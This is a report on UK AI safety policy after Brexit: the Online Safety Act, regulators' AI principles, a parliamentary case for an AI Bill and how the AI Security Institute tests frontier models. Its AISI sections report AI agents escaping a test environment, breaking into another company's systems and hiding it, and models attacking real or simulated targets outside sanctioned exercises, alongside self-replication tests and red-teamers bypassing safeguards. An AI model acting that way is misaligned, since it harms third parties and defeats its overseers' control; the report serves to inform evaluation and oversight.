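# AI safety in the United Kingdom after Brexit and the Online Safety Act

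## Background: Brexit, AI safety and online safety

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Regulators apply existing laws to AI in their own fields, and the companies that build the most capable AI voluntarily cooperate with a government testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which applies to some AI products because it covers certain services that people use to find or share material online. This arrangement took shape after the UK left the European Union, while the EU was writing two large laws on AI and online platforms.

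### When EU law stopped binding Great Britain

The UK left the EU on 31 January 2020, but EU law continued to apply during a transition period that lasted until the end of that year. After that, the UK no longer had to keep its laws in line with the EU's, according to SPICe Spotlight's *Brexit FAQs* (2021), written by the Scottish Parliament's researchers.

Parliament arranged for a one-off copy of the EU law already on the UK's books, so laws the EU enacted afterwards were not included. The *European Union (Withdrawal Agreement) Act 2020* moved the copying from the day of departure to the end of the transition, according to its official notes. Law Wales' *Retained EU law*, a Welsh Government page, gives that time as 11pm on 31 December 2020. Over 1,000 pieces of UK legislation amended the copy at the same moment so that it would work domestically, for example by removing references to the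 EU.

Both of the EU laws relevant to this subject were passed after the transition ended. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and other intermediaries, is dated 19 October 2022. The European Parliament's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives 16 November 2022 for its entry into force and 17 February 2024 for its general application. The AI Act had not even been proposed when the transition ended. The European Commission put it forward in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024). The UK Parliament therefore never had to repeal or reject either law. If the UK had still been a member, both would have applied without a vote at Westminster because, although they are called acts, they are EU regulations, which bind every member state automatically.

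The term used here is "Great Britain" rather than "the United Kingdom" because some EU product rules still apply in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, the UK–EU agreement on its trading position. The AI Act is not currently one of those rules. In August 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) reported that the EU had told the UK it thinks the Act should apply in Northern Ireland, and that the UK had not yet decided. Some EU rules on AI will apply there regardless, because the EU is to add requirements to its machinery law for AI that performs safety functions in certain machines. These requirements must apply from 2 August 2028.

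British companies must still follow EU law when they do business in the EU after Brexit. The Digital Services Act, for example, covers services offered to people in the EU wherever the provider is based.

### Two meanings of "safety"

Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, written for the House of Commons Library, that the UK government has interpreted AI safety as the "prevention and mitigation of harms" from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. That definition is broad enough to cover almost anything, but in practice the term refers in British policy to two kinds of work, which developed separately and are carried out by different bodies.

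One aim of AI safety is to prevent severe harm from powerful AI. The usual worries are that someone will use AI to make a weapon or mount a cyberattack, or that people will lose control of the AI itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research on such risks with guidance from more than 100 experts, under a mandate from the summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The evidence is uneven. For biological weapons, it consists largely of tests that could not rule out that a model would give a novice meaningful help, which led several companies to release models with extra safeguards in 2025. For cyberattacks, AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations.

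Loss of control was long the most speculative of the three, but it has become less so. Rough describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing them. Once online, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, and tried to hide what they had done. The incident was far less serious than the catastrophe some researchers fear, but it happened outside the laboratory and affected another company.

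AISI works on safety in this sense. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Researchers still disagree about which risks are real, how likely they are and where to look for them. Some examine the model and its abilities, while others, as Rough reports, think safety depends on the setting in which people use it.

The other meaning is the protection of people from illegal or harmful material online. It is the older of the two in British policy and did not begin with AI. Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible in 2018 and 2019, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *The Online Safety Act* (2026) that his department had produced a white paper, a statement of the government's plans, on "online harms". The Online Safety Act grew out of that paper and became law on 26 October 2023. According to Woodhouse's *The Online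 Safety Act* (2026), the Act requires services to have systems to keep all users safe from illegal content, such as terrorist material or images of child sexual abuse. They must also protect under-18s from content that is legal but harmful to them, such as encouragement of self-harm or eating disorders.

This second kind of harm does not require advanced technology. A modest image generator that would be useless for attacking a power grid can still produce a sexual image of a real person without her consent. Conversely, a very capable unreleased model puts no content in front of the public, but it could break out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did.

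The two subjects still overlap. Bengio and colleagues count AI-made scams, blackmail and intimate images among the malicious uses of general-purpose AI, and Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* confirms that AI-generated content which users share on a platform falls under the same rules as human-made content. The two subjects came together in 2026, when people used Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, to make sexualised images. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social media platform where such images circulated. In early February, Ofcom decided against investigating xAI over the standalone Grok app, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. The Act covers only particular types of service, even though images from the app were just as harmful.

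Ministers' titles reflect the same uncertainty. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan was Minister for AI and Online Safety at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By December online safety had its own minister, Ian Murray, and the announcements came from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

### Models, services and the companies behind them

Suppose a customer types a question about a late sofa into the chat window on a furniture shop's website and gets a reply in good English within seconds.

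The model composes the reply. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a model as a computer program, often based on machine learning, that processes inputs and generates outputs. A company trained this model on an immense number of examples, rather than writing out replies or rules for producing them, and then refined it with further training. The initial training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Each round of training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what output follows from a given input. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The shop pays to use a model that someone else made.

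The service is what the customer uses. It includes the model, the chat window, a connection to the shop's delivery records and perhaps a filter that blocks abusive or dangerous replies. Technical writers often call this combination a "system". Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The difference matters greatly in UK law because two services can use the same model and the Online Safety Act may cover only the one that searches the live internet.

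A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. An unchanged model can lose the label within months as more capable ones are released. Our shop may well not need a frontier model, since an older and cheaper one can tell a customer where the sofa is. If the shop pays for the best available, its chat window runs on the kind of model that AISI was set up to test.

The company that trained the model is its developer, the shop is the deployer, and the person asking about the sofa is a user. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines a developer of general-purpose AI as one that creates the underlying models, and a deployer as one that puts AI systems into products or services for its own staff or for customers. It took these definitions from American and Australian government standards. The 2025 *International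 AI Safety Report* has a broader definition of developer that also covers any organisation that integrates or adapts a model, which would include the shop's web team. British debate about frontier AI mostly keeps to the narrower sense. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, for instance, promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it trains GPT-5 and runs ChatGPT. A developer that uses a new model internally before release is already a deployer, even though the public has nothing to examine and no online service exists.

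The division of labour can also break down when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, as some do. The shop could then run the model on its own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer would have no practical way to take the model back.

### Four kinds of rule, and what follows when a company breaks them

An Act of Parliament binds companies whether or not they agree to it. If a service fails in its duties under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine the provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A provider with £1 billion in qualifying revenue could therefore be fined up to £100 million. Ofcom can also ask a court to order other companies to withdraw their services from the provider or block access to its site. Woodhouse records that Ofcom has fined platforms for failing to protect users from illegal content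 and pornography.

In the UK, regulations are laws that ministers make under a power in a statute. (EU regulations, such as the AI Act, are closer to statutes.) Parliament has less say over regulations than over statutes. Depending on the procedure, either Parliament must approve a draft, or the minister signs the regulations first and Parliament has 40 sitting days to object. Some powers, which lawyers call Henry VIII powers, let ministers change Acts of Parliament. A company that breaks regulations breaks the law and faces whatever penalty the regulations or the parent Act set.

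Such a power, however, places no duties on companies until ministers use it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government make regulations on illegal AI-generated content, and Rough found in October 2026 that it had not yet done so. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), published on 8 December, opened a consultation on how to use the power and promised regulations in 2027. In the meantime, the Online Safety Act does not require a company to assess the risk of illegal content from a standalone chatbot, meaning one that neither searches the live internet nor lets users share its answers on the service.

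Ofcom writes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act that list measures services can take to meet their duties. A provider that takes these measures is treated as having complied. Not taking them is not in itself an offence, but the provider must then meet its duties in another way, and Ofcom can penalise it if it fails to do so.

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no UK law obliges it to keep. In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that AISI had been unable to get access to some developers' models for testing before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* says such refusals contravened what had been agreed at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The committee asked the next government to name the developers, though this would put pressure only on companies that minded the embarrassment. It could propose little else under existing law because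 no regulator could fine a company for refusing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that voluntary cooperation still does not guarantee that companies will provide access to new models before release, disclose incidents, or act when the government's assessment of a model differs from their own.

*Governance of AI*, a report by MPs, dates the UK's white paper on AI to March 2023. The white paper proposed principles for existing regulators to apply. White papers do not bind companies, so a company that breaches one of these principles faces no legal consequence unless it also breaks a law that one of those regulators enforces.

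### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The government publishes its white paper on online harms |
| 31 January 2020 | The UK leaves the EU |
| 31 December 2020 | The transition period ends, and with it the general force of EU law in Great Britain |
| 19 October 2022 | The EU adopts the Digital Services Act |
| March 2023 | The government publishes its white paper on AI |
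| 26 October 2023 | The Online Safety Act receives Royal Assent |
| November 2023 | The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| March 2025 | The Online Safety Act's illegal content duties take effect |
| February 2026 | Ofcom continues to investigate X but decides against investigating xAI over the standalone Grok app |
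| 8 December 2026 | The government opens its consultation on bringing more AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act |

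## AI principles applied by existing regulators

In March 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. In its foreword, the Conservative minister Michelle Donelan wrote that leaving the EU had freed the UK to set its own approach. DSIT initially proposed no AI law, and no AI regulator. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own fields.

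### The five principles

- **Safety, security and robustness:** an AI system should work reliably and resist attack throughout its life, and the organisations responsible should keep checking it for risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand how the system reaches its decisions, to a degree that matches the risk.
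- **Fairness:** a system should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who answers for the system at each stage, from design to use.
- **Contestability and redress:** where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a decision that harms them.

DSIT described AI as adaptive, because it works from patterns in its training data and can do things its programmers did not foresee, and as autonomous, because some systems make decisions without continuous human control. It avoided a strict legal definition, and a loose description was enough because no legal duty depended on it. DSIT also declined to label whole technologies or industries as high-risk. It reasoned that a chatbot sorting customer requests for a clothes shop needs different treatment from a similar one helping to diagnose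 illness.

DSIT rejected a new AI regulator mainly because it thought risk depends on how AI is used, so the regulators who already understood medicine, banking or employment should judge it. It thought a new body covering every sector would add confusion and probably conflict with them. The department admitted that companies had complained of a "complex patchwork" of existing rules, that some risks fell between regulators, and that some regulators had few staff who understood AI. Its remedy was a team inside government to monitor risks and help regulators coordinate.

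DSIT kept the principles out of statute at first because it feared that "rigid and onerous" requirements would hold back innovation and be hard to change as the technology developed. It cited Sir Patrick Vallance's review of technology regulation, which had warned against legislating too early. DSIT expected to introduce a duty later, when parliamentary time allowed, requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Regulators would have had to show that they had considered each principle, though they could still decide that one of them required no action in their field. Some regulators had told DSIT that without such a duty they lacked a legal basis for considering the principles.

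The fifth principle depended on existing law. DSIT stated that its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress, so a person harmed by an AI decision could challenge it only if another law already allowed them to.

Most people who answered the consultation thought those existing routes were inadequate. Most also supported the duty on regulators, and around a third wanted further legal measures. In its response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (February 2024), DSIT still kept the principles non-statutory but promised to review the decision. It gave regulators a shared £10 million to build their AI expertise, asked a number of them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024, and promised to look for gaps in their powers. It also accepted that every country would eventually need some binding rules, and was considering them for the developers of the most capable models.

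### One hiring tool and the regulators that could act on it

To show how the principles would work, DSIT invented a company called Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software reads application forms and draws up a shortlist. Such software may repeat old prejudices, because it can learn from past decisions that favoured some groups over others. It might, for example, rank women below equally qualified men for engineering jobs.

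An application form contains personal data, so the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, could act. Data protection law requires companies to process personal data fairly. If software alone makes a decision with a significant effect on someone, the company must also tell them about it and let them contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allowed companies to make such decisions in more circumstances but kept these safeguards. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the ICO can demand information, carry out a compulsory audit, order a company to stop processing the data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

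Bias in hiring software falls under the Equality Act 2010. An employer that applies the same test to everyone still breaks the law if the test puts women at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. A rejected applicant can take the employer to a tribunal. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate, issue a notice that the employer has acted unlawfully, and ask a court to order the employer to stop, but it cannot impose a fine. Both routes require someone to notice a pattern, but a single applicant sees only her own rejection and may not know that software was involved.

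The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) does not regulate a hiring tool, but if the same developer sold software that examined photographs of moles for signs of cancer, that software would be a medical device. The developer would have to show that it met safety requirements before putting it on the market, and an independent body would have to assess it unless it fell into the lowest risk class. The MHRA can also order an unsafe device off the market. Patients therefore have a protection that job applicants lack, because the software must meet safety requirements before it is used.

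A national commission on AI in healthcare recommended rolling out new tools in stages, monitoring them continuously and giving the MHRA stronger enforcement powers, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026).

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would become involved if a bank bought the hiring tool, because it supervises how banks manage their staff and systems. It would take more interest in software that refused loans or set insurance premiums. The FCA can fine a bank, restrict its business or withdraw its permission to operate, and it can hold named senior managers responsible. It usually acts against the bank rather than the technology company that supplied the software.

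MPs on the Treasury Committee thought the financial regulators were using these powers too timidly. BLG's *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators' Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the MPs concluded that the government, the FCA and the Bank of England were "not doing enough" about the risks of AI. They asked the FCA to explain how its existing rules apply to AI and when senior managers are accountable for harm caused by AI. According to the law firm HFW, they also wanted the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties". This would bring those suppliers under the financial regulators' direct oversight and partly close the gap in oversight between banks and their suppliers.

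The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could do little about how hiring software ranks women. It could act if rival suppliers of the software agreed on their prices, or if a company sold jobseekers an application-writing tool with false claims about its success. In either case it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law without going to court.

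DSIT hoped that the ICO, the equality commission and the inspectorate for employment agencies would address this spread of responsibilities by issuing joint guidance. They would explain to a company such as Good AI Recruitment how to test for bias, what to disclose and how to handle complaints. The guidance could save an honest company a good deal of legal advice but, like the principles, it would not be binding.

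### From AI principles to a duty to promote growth

The Conservatives lost office in July 2024 without introducing the duty to consider the principles. The Labour government continued to rely on existing regulators and laws, but promised separate legislation for the most powerful models. It then turned to how regulators might speed up the use of AI.

The *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, made 50 recommendations, and ministers broadly accepted them. Clifford wanted regulators to get more money for AI skills and to report every year on how they had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth in their sectors. He suggested that if this proved too little, the government might create a central body with the power to license trials of AI products that would override the rules of individual sectors.

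Part of that idea returned as the AI Growth Lab, on which the government sought evidence between October 2025 and January 2026. In an ordinary regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product while a regulator watches and advises. The MHRA runs one for medical AI, the AI Airlock, and announced a version for mental health technologies in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026). DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) describes a sandbox that would cover the whole economy and in which the government could also modify rules that hinder a product, subject to safeguards and monitoring.

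Whether this is safe depends on which rules the lab could modify. In the House of Lords on 26 March 2026, the Liberal Democrat Earl Russell asked the government to confirm that the lab could never modify safety obligations, and asked why ministers were so reluctant to put safety duties into an AI Bill. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that the lab would have safeguards (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

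The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, in which the government announces its planned laws, included a Regulating for Growth Bill. *UK businesses to get sandboxes, growth duty expands under regulatory reform bill* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the bill would provide the sandbox powers and strengthen regulators' duty to promote economic growth. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government says growth would carry more weight in regulators' decisions without undermining core objectives such as safety. Regulators could consider both growth and fairness, as DSIT's white paper had asked. But ministers expected in 2023 to put the AI principles into a statutory duty, and in 2026 they chose to strengthen the growth duty.

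### The Joint Committee on Human Rights' case for an AI Bill

The most thorough parliamentary criticism of this approach came from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six MPs and six peers. In July 2025 it began an inquiry into whether existing law protected human rights from AI. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions, with witnesses including academics, campaigners, regulators, technology companies and the minister for AI. It published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September.

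The committee heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. Such testimony can establish that a harm happens and where, but it is a poor guide to how often, partly because, as the committee said, people often do not know that an AI system has affected them. This also keeps people from complaining to regulators or going to court, so a low number of cases would not show that existing law was working.

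The committee called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". It found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI, but no single body coordinates them. DSIT had identified much the same problem in 2023 and had promised central coordination to fix it.

The committee's other main complaint concerned timing and responsibility. According to its summary of findings, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), UK law applies to AI mainly once someone puts a system to use, and regulators lack the power to test systems before release or to block dangerous ones. This claim is too broad for medical devices, which the law does check before sale, but it fits the hiring tool well. The employer answers for the tool's decisions even though the developer chose the training data and is better placed to find the bias. The committee found that large developers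 have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the often smaller organisations that deploy their systems.

The committee called for an AI Bill that would place duties on everyone in the supply chain, according to their role and the seriousness of the risk. Simple uses such as shopping or planning a party would face light requirements. Systems with a high risk of violating human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. The committee would ban some uses outright, including subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions, and the details would be settled after a public consultation. Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the proposed ban would also cover the development of very powerful AI that risked causing widespread harm, including by escaping human control.

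Under such a law, the developer would have to check the hiring tool for bias before selling it. The employer would have to tell applicants that it used AI and for what purpose. A recruiter's approval alone would not make the software's shortlist a human decision, because the committee wants the law to require more than the presence of a "human in the loop".

A new independent regulator would take complaints, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. The committee did not accept that this had to reduce growth, and said businesses should face no unjustified burdens.

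### Whether existing law is enough

The best support for the government's position came from outside government, from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. In July 2026 it concluded that the law of England and Wales could largely deal with harm caused by AI without special liability rules, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Courts can apply existing law on contract, negligence, product liability and defamation, much as they have with earlier technologies.

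One of the taskforce's examples was an NHS trust using a faulty AI diagnostic tool. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that the trust could not escape liability to a patient by blaming the developer, but could seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute. The patient would get compensation without having to work out which company in the supply chain made the mistake.

This only partly answers the committee. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects companies to divide liability mainly through contracts, and a small buyer can rarely renegotiate a large developer's contract. Another law firm, TLT (2026), says that companies that build applications on someone else's model may be unable to disclaim all liability to their customers or to pass it back to the model's developer. If TLT is right, the committee was correct that liability tends to move away from the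 companies that make the underlying models, but some of it stays with the firms in between rather than reaching the final deployer.

The two bodies also addressed different questions. The taskforce asked whether a person who has suffered harm can sue, and it recognised that proving what caused the harm would be among the hardest issues. The committee wanted to prevent the harm and to help people who never learn that AI played a part. A negligence claim is of little use to an applicant who does not know that software rejected her. Compulsory disclosure and checks before sale would help her in ways that existing law does not, whether or not a new regulator is needed.

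Technology companies raised a different objection. Executives from Meta and Microsoft told the committee on 25 February 2026 that they would welcome more consistent standards around the world, as Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported. The committee agreed that governments should cooperate, but saw no reason for the UK to wait.

Ministers have sounded less certain than DSIT did in 2023. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, and Kanishka Narayan, who had given evidence to the inquiry as AI minister, received a more senior version of the job with a seat at Cabinet. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee that the government was examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond to AI, and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By December Jonathan Reynolds,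 the Business Secretary, was arguing that a UK law could mean the country lost access to the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

The government owed the human rights committee a formal reply by 14 November, but neither statement was one. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), written three days after the deadline, campaigners and academics complained to Burnham that no reply had appeared. Privacy International, which had given evidence to the inquiry, also records that the deadline passed without any commitments from the government.

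## How the AI Security Institute tests models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before public release. AISI is not a regulator. It needs the developer's agreement to see an unreleased model, and it cannot block a release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that UK regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release.

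### From taskforce to institute

AISI grew out of a research team that the government began to assemble in April 2023, first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and, by that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce, which had £100 million. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, traces the institute to a Downing Street meeting that year, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute.

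The founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), described the release of ChatGPT as a "Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute's mission was to minimise surprise from sudden advances in AI. It would evaluate advanced models, research ways to make them safer, and share its findings with other governments and researchers. The paper made clear that the institute would not be a regulator. It could therefore start work without waiting for an Act of Parliament, but it had no legal right to examine models.

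Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The change put national security and crime at the centre of its work, and a new team, run jointly with the Home Office, would study how criminals use AI for purposes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although ministers had listed bias and misinformation among its subjects in 2023. A job applicant rejected by biased software can therefore expect little help from the institute, and depends on the regulators and courts described in the previous section.

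The institute's remit still included the possible loss of human control over AI. Kyle wrote to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute also continued to study wider social questions, and later published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people.

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within DSIT and has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its directors are Henry de Zoete, whom press reports also call its chief executive, and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also advising Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI when The Star interviewed her in May 2026.

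On 24 October 2026, a few days before the Budget, the government promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists this as a single sum but gives the money for research on jobs as an amount per year, so the £120 million should not be read as an annual budget. A new programme on biological threats received £165 million. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the whole package for AI safety and British technology firms at over £700 million.

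### One evaluation from access to publication

In November 2026 AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a company's computer network without human help.

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI tested a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI supplied this version without its cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make the model refuse to help with hacking or limit how much it helps. Testing without them measures what the model can do if the safeguards fail. AISI made clear when it published the results that they do not measure what an ordinary customer can get from the finished product.

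**Choice of risk area.** AISI's technical work covers dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act outside their instructions. AISI chose a new cyber test partly because an older one, The Last Ones, had become too easy. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Once the best models can pass a test, it no longer shows which of them is more capable, or by how much.

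AISI therefore built harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. In earlier simulations, AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find. The technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had no planted route, so a model had to find one that the designers had missed.

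The simplest automated tests are sets of questions or short puzzles that a computer can mark. A simulated network, which security specialists call a cyber range, is much harder because the model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in the right order and recover when one fails. AISI gave this task to three OpenAI models more than once, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

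| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Most headlines used those figures, but the medians better reflect a typical run's time and cost.

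Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% on this network would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve, as this one did.

The models' methods also surprised AISI. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Known defences can, at least in principle, stop an attacker limited to known techniques. De Zoete wrote on X that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

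**Expert red-teaming.** In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. AISI uses them particularly to examine safeguards, since an automated test can miss a weakness that an inventive person would find. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its experts had got past the safeguards of every system they tested, though some newer safeguards took them hours instead of minutes. For Zero Energy, security experts also reviewed the network's design for weaknesses before the test began.

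AISI often measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to complete it. A task that takes an expert an hour counts as a one-hour task, however long the model spends on it. This puts very different tasks on a common scale, which AISI has used to track models' cyber abilities over several years.

Some press coverage of Zero Energy implied a comparison with human attackers that AISI had not made. It compared the five hours the model spent attacking the network with the five months people had spent on it but, as Thesis9 points out, those people were building the network. A proper baseline would have human attackers attempt the same network under the same conditions.

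OpenAI published its own safety document for the model on 17 November, four days after AISI's testing ended. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework, and AISI's results supported that rating. One of OpenAI's criteria for that rating is whether a model given only a general goal can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from beginning to end.

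OpenAI told *The Guardian* that after AISI's test it launched the model with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help and extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access. This does not establish that AISI's findings caused the changes, because OpenAI had its own tests and reasons to be careful.

**Publication.** AISI published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the release, but it does not publish everything. When it set out its approach in 2024, it planned to release only selected results and to keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could prepare a model for the tests. Another reason to withhold material is that a full account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Outsiders therefore cannot always check AISI's work, and without a complete list of tests they cannot judge whether the published ones are typical.

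### Results in biology and autonomy

AISI can build a copy of a company network and let a model attack it. It has no similarly safe way to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so it tests parts of the problem, such as whether the model can answer expert questions or help a beginner plan laboratory work.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models were up to 90% better than experts with doctorates at working out why a laboratory experiment had gone wrong. This figure is relative, so if the experts had solved 40% of the problems, a model that did 90% better would have solved 76%. AISI also found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure with help from AI as with only the internet.

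The second result is better evidence of the risk because it measures what a person can do with the model, while the first measures only the model's knowledge. But the second result covers only a written plan. Someone who meant to cause harm would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to avoid detection. These findings are a year old, and the models have improved since.

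In its work on autonomy, AISI studies whether a model could act without human control and whether it tends to do so. On the first question, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. Success rates in simplified tests of these skills rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Passing such tests does not mean a model could spread in the real world, where companies monitor their machines and shut down accounts with unusual activity.

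A pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra addressed the second question. It followed several incidents in which AI systems told only to complete a cybersecurity exercise attacked real targets outside it. OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face in the summer, and AISI had published its own incident report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. Some of the systems carried out supply-chain attacks, compromising a supplier to reach the organisations that rely on it.

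AISI gave GPT-6 Astra similar exercises, but another AI program simulated everything outside the model, including the computers it appeared to attack, so nothing the model did could reach a real system. AISI also switched off the filters that would normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model carried out a range of unsanctioned attacks, at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

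Incidents earlier in the year, in which other models did much the same on live systems, make this result harder to dismiss. Without them, the simulation might be only weak evidence of real behaviour. The result also means that a more capable model was not more obedient, at least in this respect.

AISI has also measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the leading closed models, which people can use only through a developer that can supervise them. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can remove its safeguards, so testing a closed model with its safeguards off also gives a rough forecast of the abilities that may be freely available within a year.

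### What the tests cannot show

A success in one of these tests is stronger evidence than a failure, because a model may fail even if it has the ability, if the testers haven't found the right instructions or given it enough time. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more computing or different prompting. For the same reason, it described the successes of the two Astra models as "a floor, not a ceiling". Researchers call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation", and there is no agreed standard for how much is enough.

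Limited time makes testing harder. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before OpenAI published its safety document, and one run typically lasted 15 hours, so AISI could fit in twelve runs only by carrying out several at once. A criminal group or foreign intelligence service could spend months on the same model after its release and learn from other people's attempts.

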